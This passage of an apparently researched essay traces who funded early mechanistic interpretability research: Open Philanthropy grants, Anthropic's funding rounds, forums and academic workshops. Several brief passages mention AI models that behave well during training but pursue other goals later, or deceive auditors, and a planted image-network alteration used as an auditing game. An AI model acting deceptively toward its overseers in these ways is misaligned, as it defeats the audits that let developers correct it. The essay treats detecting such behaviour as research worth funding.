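That figure is only a convention, because nobody can say which donor's dollars paid which researcher once the money is in one account. Without the $30 million, OpenAI might have cut some other project and kept Olah, or sought money from investors sooner. The arrangement also didn't last long. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 as the new for-profit company took over, and Olah was no longer among the nonprofit's reported employees in 2020, when the circuits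 articles began to appear.

No known safety grant went to the circuits team itself, but while the team was forming, a safety donor supplied between a fifth and a quarter of the donations its employer depended on. The verdict on the origin claim therefore needs a small correction, because the donor made a real, though unintended, contribution to interpretability.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

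On 28 May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk, led the round. Anthropic (2021) also named Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of new technology. It did not name the other investors or say how much each investor put in.

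In that announcement, Anthropic listed "Circuit-Based Interpretability" among its team's earlier research and wrote that it would use the money for computationally intensive research on large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Tools for making models more interpretable were one of three subjects it planned to focus on. An investor who read this would have known they were partly funding interpretability research. Open Philanthropy could not have known the same about OpenAI in 2017.

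The second round, of $580 million, was nearly five times as large. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates it to 29 April 2022. Bankman-Fried led the round, and the other investors included two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as well as Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). If all of it went into this round, FTX supplied 86 per cent of the round and 71 per cent of everything Anthropic had raised by then.

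In the second announcement, Anthropic reported progress in "mathematically reverse engineering the behavior of small language models" and said it had begun to understand where pattern-matching in large ones comes from, the subject of the induction head research. It also wanted better tools for looking inside models, so it could be confident that their safeguards worked.

Anthropic had already done this research when it announced the second round, so the FTX money cannot have paid for it. If any early investors funded Anthropic's first interpretability papers, they were those in the 2021 round, which was about a fifth the size. Investment in Anthropic cannot have funded the circuits work, which came earlier. These investments are relevant to whether safety money helped the field grow and move to language models, but hardly relevant to who founded it.

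Anthropic's statements about interpretability are also poor evidence of its investors' motives. When the company raised $65 billion in May 2026 from Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, all ordinary investment firms, Anthropic (2026) again said it expected the money to advance its "safety and interpretability research". The company describes its plans in much the same way whoever is investing. The early investors' other uses of their money are better evidence. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had all supported work on AI risk. Schmidt is a more doubtful case, and McClave's reasons are harder to judge.

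### What became of the shares

*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. Anthropic's whole 2021 round raised $124 million, and the 2022 announcement does not name Moskovitz. If he bought only in 2021, his investment had at least quadrupled in value, and had probably grown much more, since he was one of several investors and did not lead the round.

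Coacci lists the stake and the OpenAI grant as examples of the couple's support for AI safety. The couple gave up the $30 million they granted to OpenAI, but their Anthropic shares made them richer, and they can now give away more than they invested. In that sense, the stake became philanthropy only when they transferred it, years after Anthropic had spent the original money on research.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 its bankruptcy managers sold Anthropic shares for $884 million, by Fortune's figure, to repay customers whose deposits FTX had lost. Counting FTX's $500 million investment as safety philanthropy would credit the safety movement for a risk that those customers bore without knowing it. The investment looked like safety money when Bankman-Fried made it, because he had backed other efforts to reduce AI risk, but the customers had never agreed to support AI safety.

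Some of Anthropic's wealth may now flow back to the donors' causes if its founders keep their pledges. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, had ever distributed. At the time, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, well under half its valuation in May 2026.

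### Two ways of counting

| Money | If only grants count | Added if safety-motivated investment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | Nothing |
| Anthropic's first round, 2021 | Nothing | Up to $124 million |
| Anthropic's second round, 2022 | Nothing | Up to $580 million, including FTX's $500 million |
| Total | $30 million | Up to $704 million |

The wider count comes to at most $734 million, about 24 times the narrow one. This is an upper limit because some of the investors may not have had safety in mind. Without FTX, the wider count is at most $234 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) puts all of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety at just over $580 million, including the one to OpenAI. Adding Anthropic's first two rounds would more than double that figure, and most of the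 total would then be purchases of shares in a single company.

Neither total is an amount spent on interpretability. Anthropic had about 40 employees when it raised the $580 million, and it intended the money for "large-scale experimental infrastructure", so most of it would not go to researchers' salaries. The company did not publish a budget for Olah's team. The team's share was surely small, but even a small share of $704 million could exceed any grant for interpretability in those years.

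One could also count only the part of an investment that resembles a gift. If ordinary investors would have paid, for example, $80 million for the shares that Tallinn and the others bought for $124 million, the remaining $44 million would be a subsidy and could fairly be counted with grants. There was no subsidy if ordinary investors would have paid the full price, however much the buyers cared about AI risk. This is the most sensible measure in principle, but outsiders can't calculate it because the offers Anthropic received in 2021 are unpublished.

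### The case against counting the investments

The investors bought part of a business and could expect a return if it did well. Their money also funded the whole company. Amodei said in the 2021 announcement that Anthropic aimed to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. Supporters of the seeding argument who count this money as support for interpretability must count it equally as support for training large language models and for the race between AI companies, which many people in the safety movement consider harmful.

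The usual reply is that few others would have backed Anthropic so early. It had no product in 2021 and expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". 80,000 Hours described it to listeners that year as a research company. Neither of its first two funding announcements names a venture capital firm among the investors. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the first two rounds make up 0.5 per cent of that. But the 2021 investors had little to judge besides the founders, without the working business that later investors could assess.

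This reply has some force for the first round, but the absence of venture firms is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's founders had led research at OpenAI, including the work on GPT-3, the best-known language model of its time, and Microsoft had already put $1 billion into a lab of this kind. The founders may well have had other offers and preferred investors who shared their concerns. Amodei said he was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission", which fits with his having had a choice. Schmidt's participation also suggests that the company appealed to more than safety donors.

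A more modest version of the reply still seems important to me, though it concerns the terms of the money more than its existence. Investors who cared about AI risk were probably more patient than a venture firm would have been, and less likely to object when a company of a few dozen people spent time reverse engineering small models that it could not sell. If so, safety-motivated investment protected the team during the year it switched from images to language. Evidence for this would have to come from the people involved, such as an offer in which a venture firm demanded an early product, or a founder's account of turning one down.

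## Did grants for interpretability come before or after the labs' work?

Grants are easier to date and classify than purchases of shares, because the funder usually publishes the date, amount and purpose. Open Philanthropy made its first call for proposals on interpretability in October 2021, 19 months after OpenAI published *Zoom In*, so by that comparison the labs were first. But safety donors had been funding related research since 2015, and some of it may have been close enough to the circuits work to change the answer.

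### The grants of 2015

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), Karnofsky spoke to the three of them in March and April 2015 as part of an investigation of machine learning. Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu, and Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, were Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers. The conversations covered, among other topics, research goals that industry and other funders might be neglecting (Open Philanthropy, 2015). So at this stage the donor was asking researchers what needed doing. If Open Philanthropy later came to value interpretability, it may have picked up the idea from people like Olah.

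The first large set of grants came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In mid-2015 it chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Elon Musk supplied most of the money, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

Two of the projects sound like interpretability. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* highlights Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon University on AI systems that explain their decisions to people. The project summary in Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* shows that these systems were mainly mobile robots. Veloso's group planned to turn a robot's logs of what it had sensed and done into explanations, so that someone could ask why it had taken a certain route. This work does not involve reverse engineering a trained network's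 weights.

The other project was about deep convolutional networks, the kind Olah was studying at Google. Its leader wanted to know why training succeeds and when to trust a network's answer. The plan was to estimate how far a new image lies from the region where the network works well, and to trust answers about distant images less. This could have made a robot safer without explaining what individual neurons did.

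The institute's money also supported a series of meetings at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, including a weekend workshop on transparency in May 2016. Three of the workshop's 20 participants worked at Google, but Olah did not attend. Safety donors were therefore interested in understanding how AI systems work internally by 2016, but the research they paid for was not an early version of the circuits work.

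Open Philanthropy reviewed its part in the programme after a year and a half. It thought the grants had probably made AI safety research look more legitimate, but that its own contribution had made little difference to this because the programme would have gone ahead anyway. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

The reviewers also believed that a programme on "explainable artificial intelligence" at DARPA, the US military's research agency, might be related to the interest and press around the grants. If the grants did help prompt it, a small philanthropic programme would have drawn a much larger funder into a neighbouring subject, which would matter a great deal to the seeding argument. But the reviewers said they had no specific information about a causal connection, so this remains a guess by a funder with some reason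 to hope it was true.

### Doctoral students, 2018 to 2021

Open Philanthropy's next relevant grants went to doctoral students. In May 2018 it committed about $1,245,000 over five years to the first seven holders of its AI fellowship. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, one of them, Ruth Fong at Oxford, wanted to understand and explain the internal representations of deep networks. The eight fellows of 2019 received about $2,325,000. Open Philanthropy describes two of them, Pratyusha Kalluri at Stanford and Julius Adebayo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as having worked on interpretability. Adebayo later co-founded the interpretability startup Guide Labs.

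If each class shared its money equally, these three students received about $760,000 in total, 30 times what Open Philanthropy gave to the Distill Prize. This is the best evidence that a safety donor was paying for interpretability research before *Zoom In*. It doesn't show that safety philanthropy created the field, because none of the three was on Olah's team. Open Philanthropy also chose fellows for their academic ability, careful reasoning and interest in AI's long-term effects, and gave them a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable, so the Open Philanthropy grants didn't set the subject.

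Open Philanthropy's ten fellows in 2020 included Dami Choi, who was interested in making the training of networks more interpretable. Open Philanthropy mentions similar interests for Jesse Mu and Collin Burns in the 2021 class. In all, six of the 30 fellows in the first four classes had such interests. A donor planning to build up interpretability would probably have chosen more.

Catherine Olsson, one of the two staff members who investigated the 2020 fellowships, was the first author of Anthropic's paper on induction heads two years later. Her move, like the personal ties behind the OpenAI grant, makes it harder to separate the donor from the lab.

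### The 2021 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy first asked for interpretability research by name in October 2021. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* covered four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback on AI systems, interpretability, and truthful AI. Anyone could apply, including people in industry, and applicants had until January 2022 to send a proposal. By default, each project could receive up to $1 million and last up to two years.

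They also had to explain how success would help prevent AI systems from taking power away from people, an answer Open Philanthropy said it would "examine critically". It was strict because its review of the 2015 grants had made it more worried about researchers who label their work safety research when they would have done it anyway.

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran the competition for Open Philanthropy, but Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the part on interpretability. Olah (2021) begins *Interpretability* by distinguishing safety problems that developers know about from those they do not. Developers can test for a known problem and train the model to avoid it. An unknown problem is harder because nobody has thought to test for it, and a model might even behave well on purpose during training and pursue other goals later. Olah hoped that auditors could find unexpected faults in a neural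 network, as software engineers do by reading code, if researchers learned to turn its weights back into algorithms that people understand.

As evidence that this was possible, he cited OpenAI's circuits articles and its study of its own CLIP model, which matches images with text. The researchers had found neurons in CLIP related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and much else. One neuron related to LGBT identity made the model more likely to choose the phrase "I feel accepted". People who checked models for bias mostly looked at a few categories, such as race and gender, so an ordinary test could miss some of what the researchers had found.

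Olah set six conditions for projects:

- They should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
- A rigorous account of a small part of a model is better than a looser account of the whole.
- The method should be able to find algorithms that nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
- It should work on standard, widely used networks.
- It should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding.
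- With enough human effort, it should be able to reach that understanding for larger models too, so the work must not grow exponentially with the model's size.

These conditions fit the circuits work closely and rule out much of the older research. A saliency map fails the first condition because it marks pixels rather than describing an algorithm. An ordinary probe may not meet the third, because the researcher decides beforehand which property to look for. Olah was open to other approaches but thought the best projects would most likely resemble his own. Through this call, a safety donor offered to pay outsiders to extend a research programme that had begun in a lab.

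The suggested projects followed from the programme's known weaknesses. Beginners could look for new features and circuits. Olah considered this low-risk because they could count on finding something interesting. More ambitious applicants could try to scale up from the largest circuit anyone had understood to a modern language model. He thought this might require finding regularities that let researchers explain many neurons at once. In the early layers of image networks, for example, many neurons detect the same feature at different angles, and recognising this can make a circuit up to 50 times simpler.

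The third direction was about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If an auditor finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, that looks like bias. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites a neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the auditor can't tell what the connection means. Olah suspected that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons, and asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger one with a single meaning per neuron. In 2023 Anthropic and several outside groups tried something close to this with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's internal activity into separate, more readable features.

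Olah also listed questions of special interest for safety, including how language models learn a new task from the text they are given. Anthropic staff published a partial answer, the induction heads paper, in March 2022, a month before Open Philanthropy announced its grant winners.

### "More willing to invest"

Olah's ultimate goal was a general method for understanding networks of any size. As a milestone, he wanted somebody to understand one modern network completely, and he suggested three ways to tell whether they had. They could explain every neuron by showing how the neurons in the previous layer produce it, give a theory that accounts for every weight, or write all the weights by hand, without consulting the original, and get a network that works the same way. His former team had roughly met all three standards for its curve detectors, but nobody had met them for a whole network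 of any complexity. The closest case was an image network in which researchers had explained about 30 per cent of the neurons.

Olah wrote that showing it could be done "might make society much more willing to invest in this kind of reverse engineering". This is very close to the seeding argument, in which philanthropists pay for a demonstration that persuades others to pay for the rest. He wrote it before the money arrived, so it can't be an attempt to take credit for a success. It shows that the field's leading researcher, who worked at a lab, thought outside grants could help make interpretability more credible, and that Open Philanthropy was willing to publish this as a reason to apply.

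Olah was expressing a hope, however, and what followed doesn't match it very well. By "society" he may have meant governments, universities and other donors as much as companies. More importantly, he expected the change to come from a complete account of a neural network. In 2025, more than three years later, Open Philanthropy still described it as a challenge just to identify which features a network represents. Companies and investors funded interpretability anyway, so they weren't persuaded by the demonstration Olah had in mind. Some smaller success may have persuaded them, and the 2021 call could have contributed to it.

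### Who won

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy announced $14,459,002 in awards and named 24 recipients in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Six of them appear to have received grants for interpretability. They were David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University, Ruth Fong of Princeton, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, and Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, who had no listed institution. The individual amounts are not public. If all 24 had received the same amount, interpretability's share would have been about $3.6 million.

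Several of these people had studied the insides of networks long before the call. Bau had helped create *Network Dissection* in 2017, and Fong had worked on internal representations since at least 2018, with support from Open Philanthropy. Grants to such people can pay for students, computing and time, but are less likely to have changed what the recipients wanted to study. One could test the call's influence by counting how many winners moved to reverse engineering from other kinds of interpretability because of it, and how many rejected applicants did the work anyway.

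### The university grants

Bau's group is an example of how this support built up. Seven months after the first award, Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for his research on large language models. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University* records that in September 2023 the funder paid for a postdoctoral post in the group for Sam Marks, initially with $116,072. In 2024 Open Philanthropy added $1,095,017 over two more years. The three later grants total about $1.8 million.

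The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic science, later awarded Northeastern $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Bau. That was five times the total of the safety donor's three grants. According to NSF, the project would let academics run experiments on the internal computations of large language models, which they could not otherwise do.

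Supporters of the seeding argument could say that the early grants helped Bau build the group that won the government's money. The dates are consistent with this, and a panel would prefer a group with recent results on language models. But Bau already had a strong academic record before Open Philanthropy funded him. The panel's reviews might show how much his recent results and his earlier record each counted, but they are normally confidential.

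At Harvard, safety donors supported Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who were known for data visualisation, largely through their work at Google. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing large-scale risks, recommended a $110,000 grant to them from the Longtermism Fund, which pools donations for that purpose. Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, says most of the money would go to a computing cluster and to graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy followed with $1 million over two years in January 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University*. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model forms an internal picture of its user and of itself. They hope for a dashboard that would display both while someone talks to the model.

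The case for the smaller grant relies on labs' research. Giving What We Can cites *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study led by Anthropic on how one neuron comes to represent several concepts, to which Wattenberg was a key contributor. It also cites OpenAI's attempt to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, which found reasonably clear explanations for only about 1,000. The donors' advisers could use the first study as evidence that Wattenberg was good at this work and the second as evidence that the problem was far from solved. In this case, the labs' research helped make interpretability credible to philanthropists, which is the reverse of the seeding argument.

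Other grants funded people outside labs and universities. Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, $70,000 for independent research. It gave $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open AI models, and expected Nora Belrose to study interpretability there and hire others to help. It also gave $50,000 to FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, for a project with Alex Tamkin, a 2020 Open Philanthropy fellow.

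The $737,000 grant to Atticus Geiger's group dates from September 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*. Part of the grant was for teaching and mentoring, so some of the benefit should appear in other people's work.

These grants and an equal share of the 2022 awards total about $10 million. This leaves out the doctoral fellowships, training programmes such as MATS and ARENA, and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that has also studied interpretability. That is much less than the $124 million Anthropic raised in its first round, though Olah's team received only part of that. But at a university, $10 million would pay for a few dozen doctoral students for several years.

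### The calls of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had more money for technical research but was less enthusiastic about interpretability. Its *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, and more if the applications were good enough. Seven of the areas came under "model transparency". They ranged from monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour to building benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods.

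A third of the research areas were in the transparency group, but only one of the eight that Open Philanthropy marked as favourites was. That area was using interpretability for something practical, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Open Philanthropy said that real-world applications had "so far been limited", and that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. It set a high bar for proposals to design more transparent models from scratch, the approach Guide Labs was taking as a business.

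In 2021, Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model and treated complete understanding as the goal. Four years later, the funder welcomed "useful kludges" and asked for new ways to find features other than sparse autoencoders, because so many researchers were already using those. This fits a donor trying to fill gaps in a crowded field better than it fits the idea that companies were still waiting for philanthropists to show that the subject deserved money.

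The following year Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, opened a pilot programme on detecting and reducing deception in AI models. Its listing, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years, along with computing and engineering help. Eric Schmidt had invested in Anthropic's first round five years earlier, so here the philanthropic programme came after his commercial investment. Olah's list of questions in 2021 had included whether a model deliberately deceives its users, and donors evidently still wanted better answers.

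### Reading the dates

| Year | Grants and calls from philanthropy | Work and money at companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute's 37 projects, including robots that explain themselves | Google: DeepDream |
| 2017 | $25,000 for the Distill Prize | Google: *Feature Visualization* |
| 2018–2019 | Fellowships for Fong, Kalluri and Adebayo | OpenAI employs Olah and his team |
| 2020 | Ten more fellowships | OpenAI: *Zoom In* (March) |
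| 2021 | Open Philanthropy's call (October) | OpenAI: CLIP's neurons; Anthropic raises $124 million (May) |
| 2022 | Six interpretability awards (April); $562,128 for Bau's research (November) | Anthropic: induction heads (March), *Toy Models of Superposition* |
| 2023 | Marks's post; $110,000 for Wattenberg and Viégas | OpenAI: GPT-2's neurons; Anthropic: sparse autoencoders |
| 2024 | $1 million for Harvard; $737,000 for Geiger's group; $1,095,017 for Bau's research | Anthropic and others continue with sparse autoencoders |
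| 2025 | $40 million call across 21 areas | Amodei: *The Urgency of Interpretability* |
| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences' call | Investors value Goodfire at $1.25 billion (February) |

The labs' lead over grantmakers is longer than the publication dates suggest, because a paper appears after the research has been funded, while a grant usually pays for future research. OpenAI was paying Olah by 2019 at the latest, about three years before Open Philanthropy announced its first awards under an interpretability heading in April 2022. Google began supporting him several years before 2019. The fellowships narrow the gap only if one counts money given to students who were free to study something else.

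Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all employed interpretability researchers before the 2021 call, so the grants that followed cannot be why they started. The grants could have led them to continue or to spend more, for instance by producing useful results at universities or researchers worth hiring. The dates alone don't show whether this happened.

The grants did come early enough to influence venture capitalists, who valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion almost four years after Open Philanthropy's first interpretability awards. But Anthropic published its work on induction heads, superposition and sparse autoencoders in the same period, so the timing doesn't show whether investors were impressed by that work or by Bau's students.

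Funders' records also omit influence that involved no payment. A student might take up interpretability because a call for proposals led them to expect funding, and then fail to win a grant. Olah's advice to Open Philanthropy in 2015 cost very little and may have shaped its later choices. Small grants from other donors may be missing too, and an early one to the right person would matter more than its size suggests. But such a grant would change the conclusion about the field's origins only if it predated *Zoom In* and paid for the circuits work itself, and none is known.

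## Did online forums make the field credible?

Grant records leave out most of the online discussion among people worried about AI risk. Much of it took place on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and on its companion site for technical safety research, the Alignment Forum. Supporters of the seeding argument say these forums helped make interpretability credible. The forums might have made it credible to safety researchers, newcomers choosing what to study, academics, or the managers who set budgets at AI companies. Only the managers' views bear directly on the credibility claim, though any of the other groups could have influenced them.

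### Olah's case reaches the safety community

In November 2019, four months before OpenAI published *Zoom In*, Evan Hubinger set out the case for interpretability in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Hubinger wrote the post after a long exchange with Olah. Little of Olah's thinking on the subject had been written down before, and Hubinger warned readers that the post was his own interpretation of it. The post gives four ways interpretability could make AI safer, starting with the one Olah thought most important.

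The first was auditing, in which developers could look inside a model before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. Olah's team at OpenAI tested its progress with a game. One researcher altered an image network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. A second researcher had to work out the alteration from the network's internals, without seeing which pictures the network got wrong. Hubinger noted that auditing would be less reliable if a model was actively trying to deceive the auditors.

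Olah also hoped that interpretability would change how people design AI systems. Machine learning researchers mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored well. With better tools, they could work out why a model succeeds and design the next one deliberately. Olah expected this to change attitudes too. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may see no reason to worry about a bigger one, but once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done so.

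The third possibility was to train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. The danger is that the model might learn to look transparent without being so.

The last was what Olah's circle called microscope AI. People would train a model to predict data, then study what it had learned instead of letting it act. With a translation system, for example, they would extract its knowledge of languages rather than ask it for translations. Olah thought such systems would probably lose out to AI agents, so he put most of his hopes in the other three.

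Hubinger also described two plans for enlarging the field. One was to convert machine learning researchers. Olah thought interpretability would appeal to people without much computing power, still offered plenty of easy discoveries, and fitted traditional scientific values. The obstacle was that universities and companies hired people for papers that beat benchmarks, which was one reason Olah had founded Distill. The other was to bring in neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace circuits and pathways in living things. Olah believed those willing to switch could get funding.

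If Olah was right about that last point, a shortage of money was not what held the field back in 2019, which weakens the seeding argument. However, Hubinger doesn't say whether the funding would come from labs, universities or safety donors. Both plans were also about recruiting scientists, and neither mentions persuading company managers.

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Olah called it a fairly accurate account of his views, but asked readers not to credit him with everything they found new. He attributed the novelty to "a separate intellectual community loosely clustered around Distill". Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had influenced the idea of microscope AI, for instance, and Nick Cammarata had coined the term. So Olah's circle had developed these ideas elsewhere, many of them while working at labs, before they appeared on the forum.

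Members of his team also joined the discussion. When a commenter, Wei Dai, asked for the earliest meaningful test of the programme, Gabriel Goh of OpenAI gave a demanding one. The team wanted an understandable network that could replace the original without any loss of accuracy, and was working towards this on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

About a year later, Daniel Filan reviewed the post for LessWrong. Filan thought the first three of Olah's reasons were good but was less convinced by microscope AI. Strong Go programs had changed how people played the game, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one. Filan also doubted that inspecting neurons by hand would work for much larger models. Filan concluded that the public evidence, even after the first circuits articles, could not convince a reader who did not defer to the optimistic researchers.

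### Who persuaded whom

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had been less hopeful about interpretability than Olah. In November 2021, soon after Open Philanthropy published the call for proposals that Olah helped write, Christiano (2021) posted *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. He wrote that he was "significantly more interested and optimistic" about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and he gave Olah a lot of credit for championing it in the meantime.

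Christiano was most excited by the experiment in which Olah's team replaced the curve detectors with a hand-written version. Switching off the original neurons had reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3 per cent, and the replacement recovered half the loss, a more modest success than Olah suggested in his later summary. Christiano added that the result might be partly noise because the sample was small, and that curve detectors might be among the easiest circuits to understand. The replacement also worked only in greyscale. He still thought replacing parts of a network without harming its performance was the right goal, and recommended completing the work on curve detectors as a first project for newcomers.

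In this case, the influence went from a lab to the safety community. Olah held a view that many safety researchers doubted, and Christiano became more optimistic after Olah's team produced results at OpenAI. Christiano was only one person, and he had worked at OpenAI himself, so he may have heard much of the argument from colleagues rather than on a forum. But he also noticed that attitudes had changed more widely. A few years earlier, he would have worried more that nobody would appreciate such difficult work. By 2021, he wrote, interest in alignment was growing and there was more agreement that interpretability was central to it.

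Christiano shared Olah's fear of a model that behaves well only during training, and hoped that even a partial understanding of its internal workings would give some warning. A company manager who did not share that fear would have needed another reason to pay for the research.

### Two communities studying the same models

Many academics who studied language models heard little of this discussion. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a second community that grew up beside theirs. The circuits work had been new in computer vision, but when it moved to language models in 2021, it entered a subject that NLP researchers already studied. Many of the newcomers had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning.

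Until mid-2023 these newcomers mostly shared their results on blogs, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. They seldom published in academic venues, and some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would help others build more dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed, though the newcomers may have thought they stayed away from the forums because they weren't interested. The forums can hardly have made interpretability credible to researchers who didn't read them.

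The two groups clashed when the newcomers began to publish at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, complained on social media that one paper ignored about five years of research, including better methods that it should have used for comparison. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

The boundary between the groups often had little to do with method. In activation patching, for example, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. Neel Nanda classed this technique as mechanistic in his popular 2022 guide to the field. He attributed it to a paper that used it to help edit a model, but he did not class that paper as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that two other groups had used the technique on neural networks in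 2020. Atticus Geiger, whose group later received funding from Open Philanthropy, led one of them.

The complaint about rediscovery was only partly fair. Earlier studies had described predictable attention heads one at a time, and Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the induction head research went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact. As the new community grew, many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic to show that they were taking part in the same conversation.

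Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with the field's popularity and say grants were part of the label's appeal. Student societies offered free pizza at discussions of AI risk and interpretability. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that researchers who had not yet started a doctorate were especially excited about the subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe also warn that some of the money could disappear if the alignment community lost interest. Their account is good evidence for the growth claim, that the safety movement made the field larger and more fashionable. But it doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effects of the forums or Anthropic's results, which often set the community's agenda.

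Some of the growth also came only from researchers renaming their existing work. An academic who had used probes since 2017 and started calling them mechanistic in 2023 would add to the field's publication count without doing a new kind of research. Counts for the early years, however, are too low because they leave out forum posts. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found three publications under "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science database for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024. They warn that such searches miss papers that don't use the term and work published on blogs. They also describe a clash between the two communities, but their account draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it is not independent confirmation.

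### From forums to conferences

The database has 23 publications for the whole of 2024, far fewer than were accepted that year at the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, held in Vienna on 27 July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers received more than 140 submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), and their page for the ICML event lists 93 accepted papers. Acceptance was easier than at the main conference, because researchers could submit papers as short as four pages and publish the same work elsewhere later, but the field had clearly found an academic audience.

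Nanda, one of the organisers and by then at Google DeepMind, announced the workshop on the Alignment Forum in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (Nanda, 2024). He called it "a lagging indicator" that the field was gaining legitimacy among academics, meaning that it reflected a change already under way.

The programme brought the two communities together. Olah and David Bau gave talks, and Naomi Saphra sat on the panel. The organisers still described industry and academia as working in fairly separate circles, with slightly different notation and terms. They attributed much of the field's rapid growth to introductory guides, coding tutorials and free software. Nanda had written one of the guides and helped write some of the software, so this judgement was not neutral. It is still plausible, because such materials let people start without a supervisor who knows the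 subject. Open Philanthropy's grant for Nanda's independent research may have paid for some of this work, in which case a small grant helped many newcomers.

The second workshop took place in San Diego in December 2025, at NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third workshop, that more than 600 people attended. The NeurIPS programme lists Sarah Wiegreffe, who had written about the divide with Saphra a year earlier, among the organisers. The others included the London director of MATS and people from Google DeepMind, universities, and the startup Guide Labs.

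*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) announced plans to hold the third workshop in Seoul in July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wanted it to include a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches", so the field was now arguing in academic venues about what it should achieve. The published figures don't give a growth rate, because the 2024 figure counts submissions and the 2025 figure counts people.

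The label also spread to older venues. In 2025, CVPR, the main computer vision conference, hosted a workshop that Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*. Olah had first used the term in work on vision. The newer community's favourite tool, the sparse autoencoder, also reached BlackboxNLP, the workshop whose founder had once complained about being ignored. Its *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists 28 full papers, including a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

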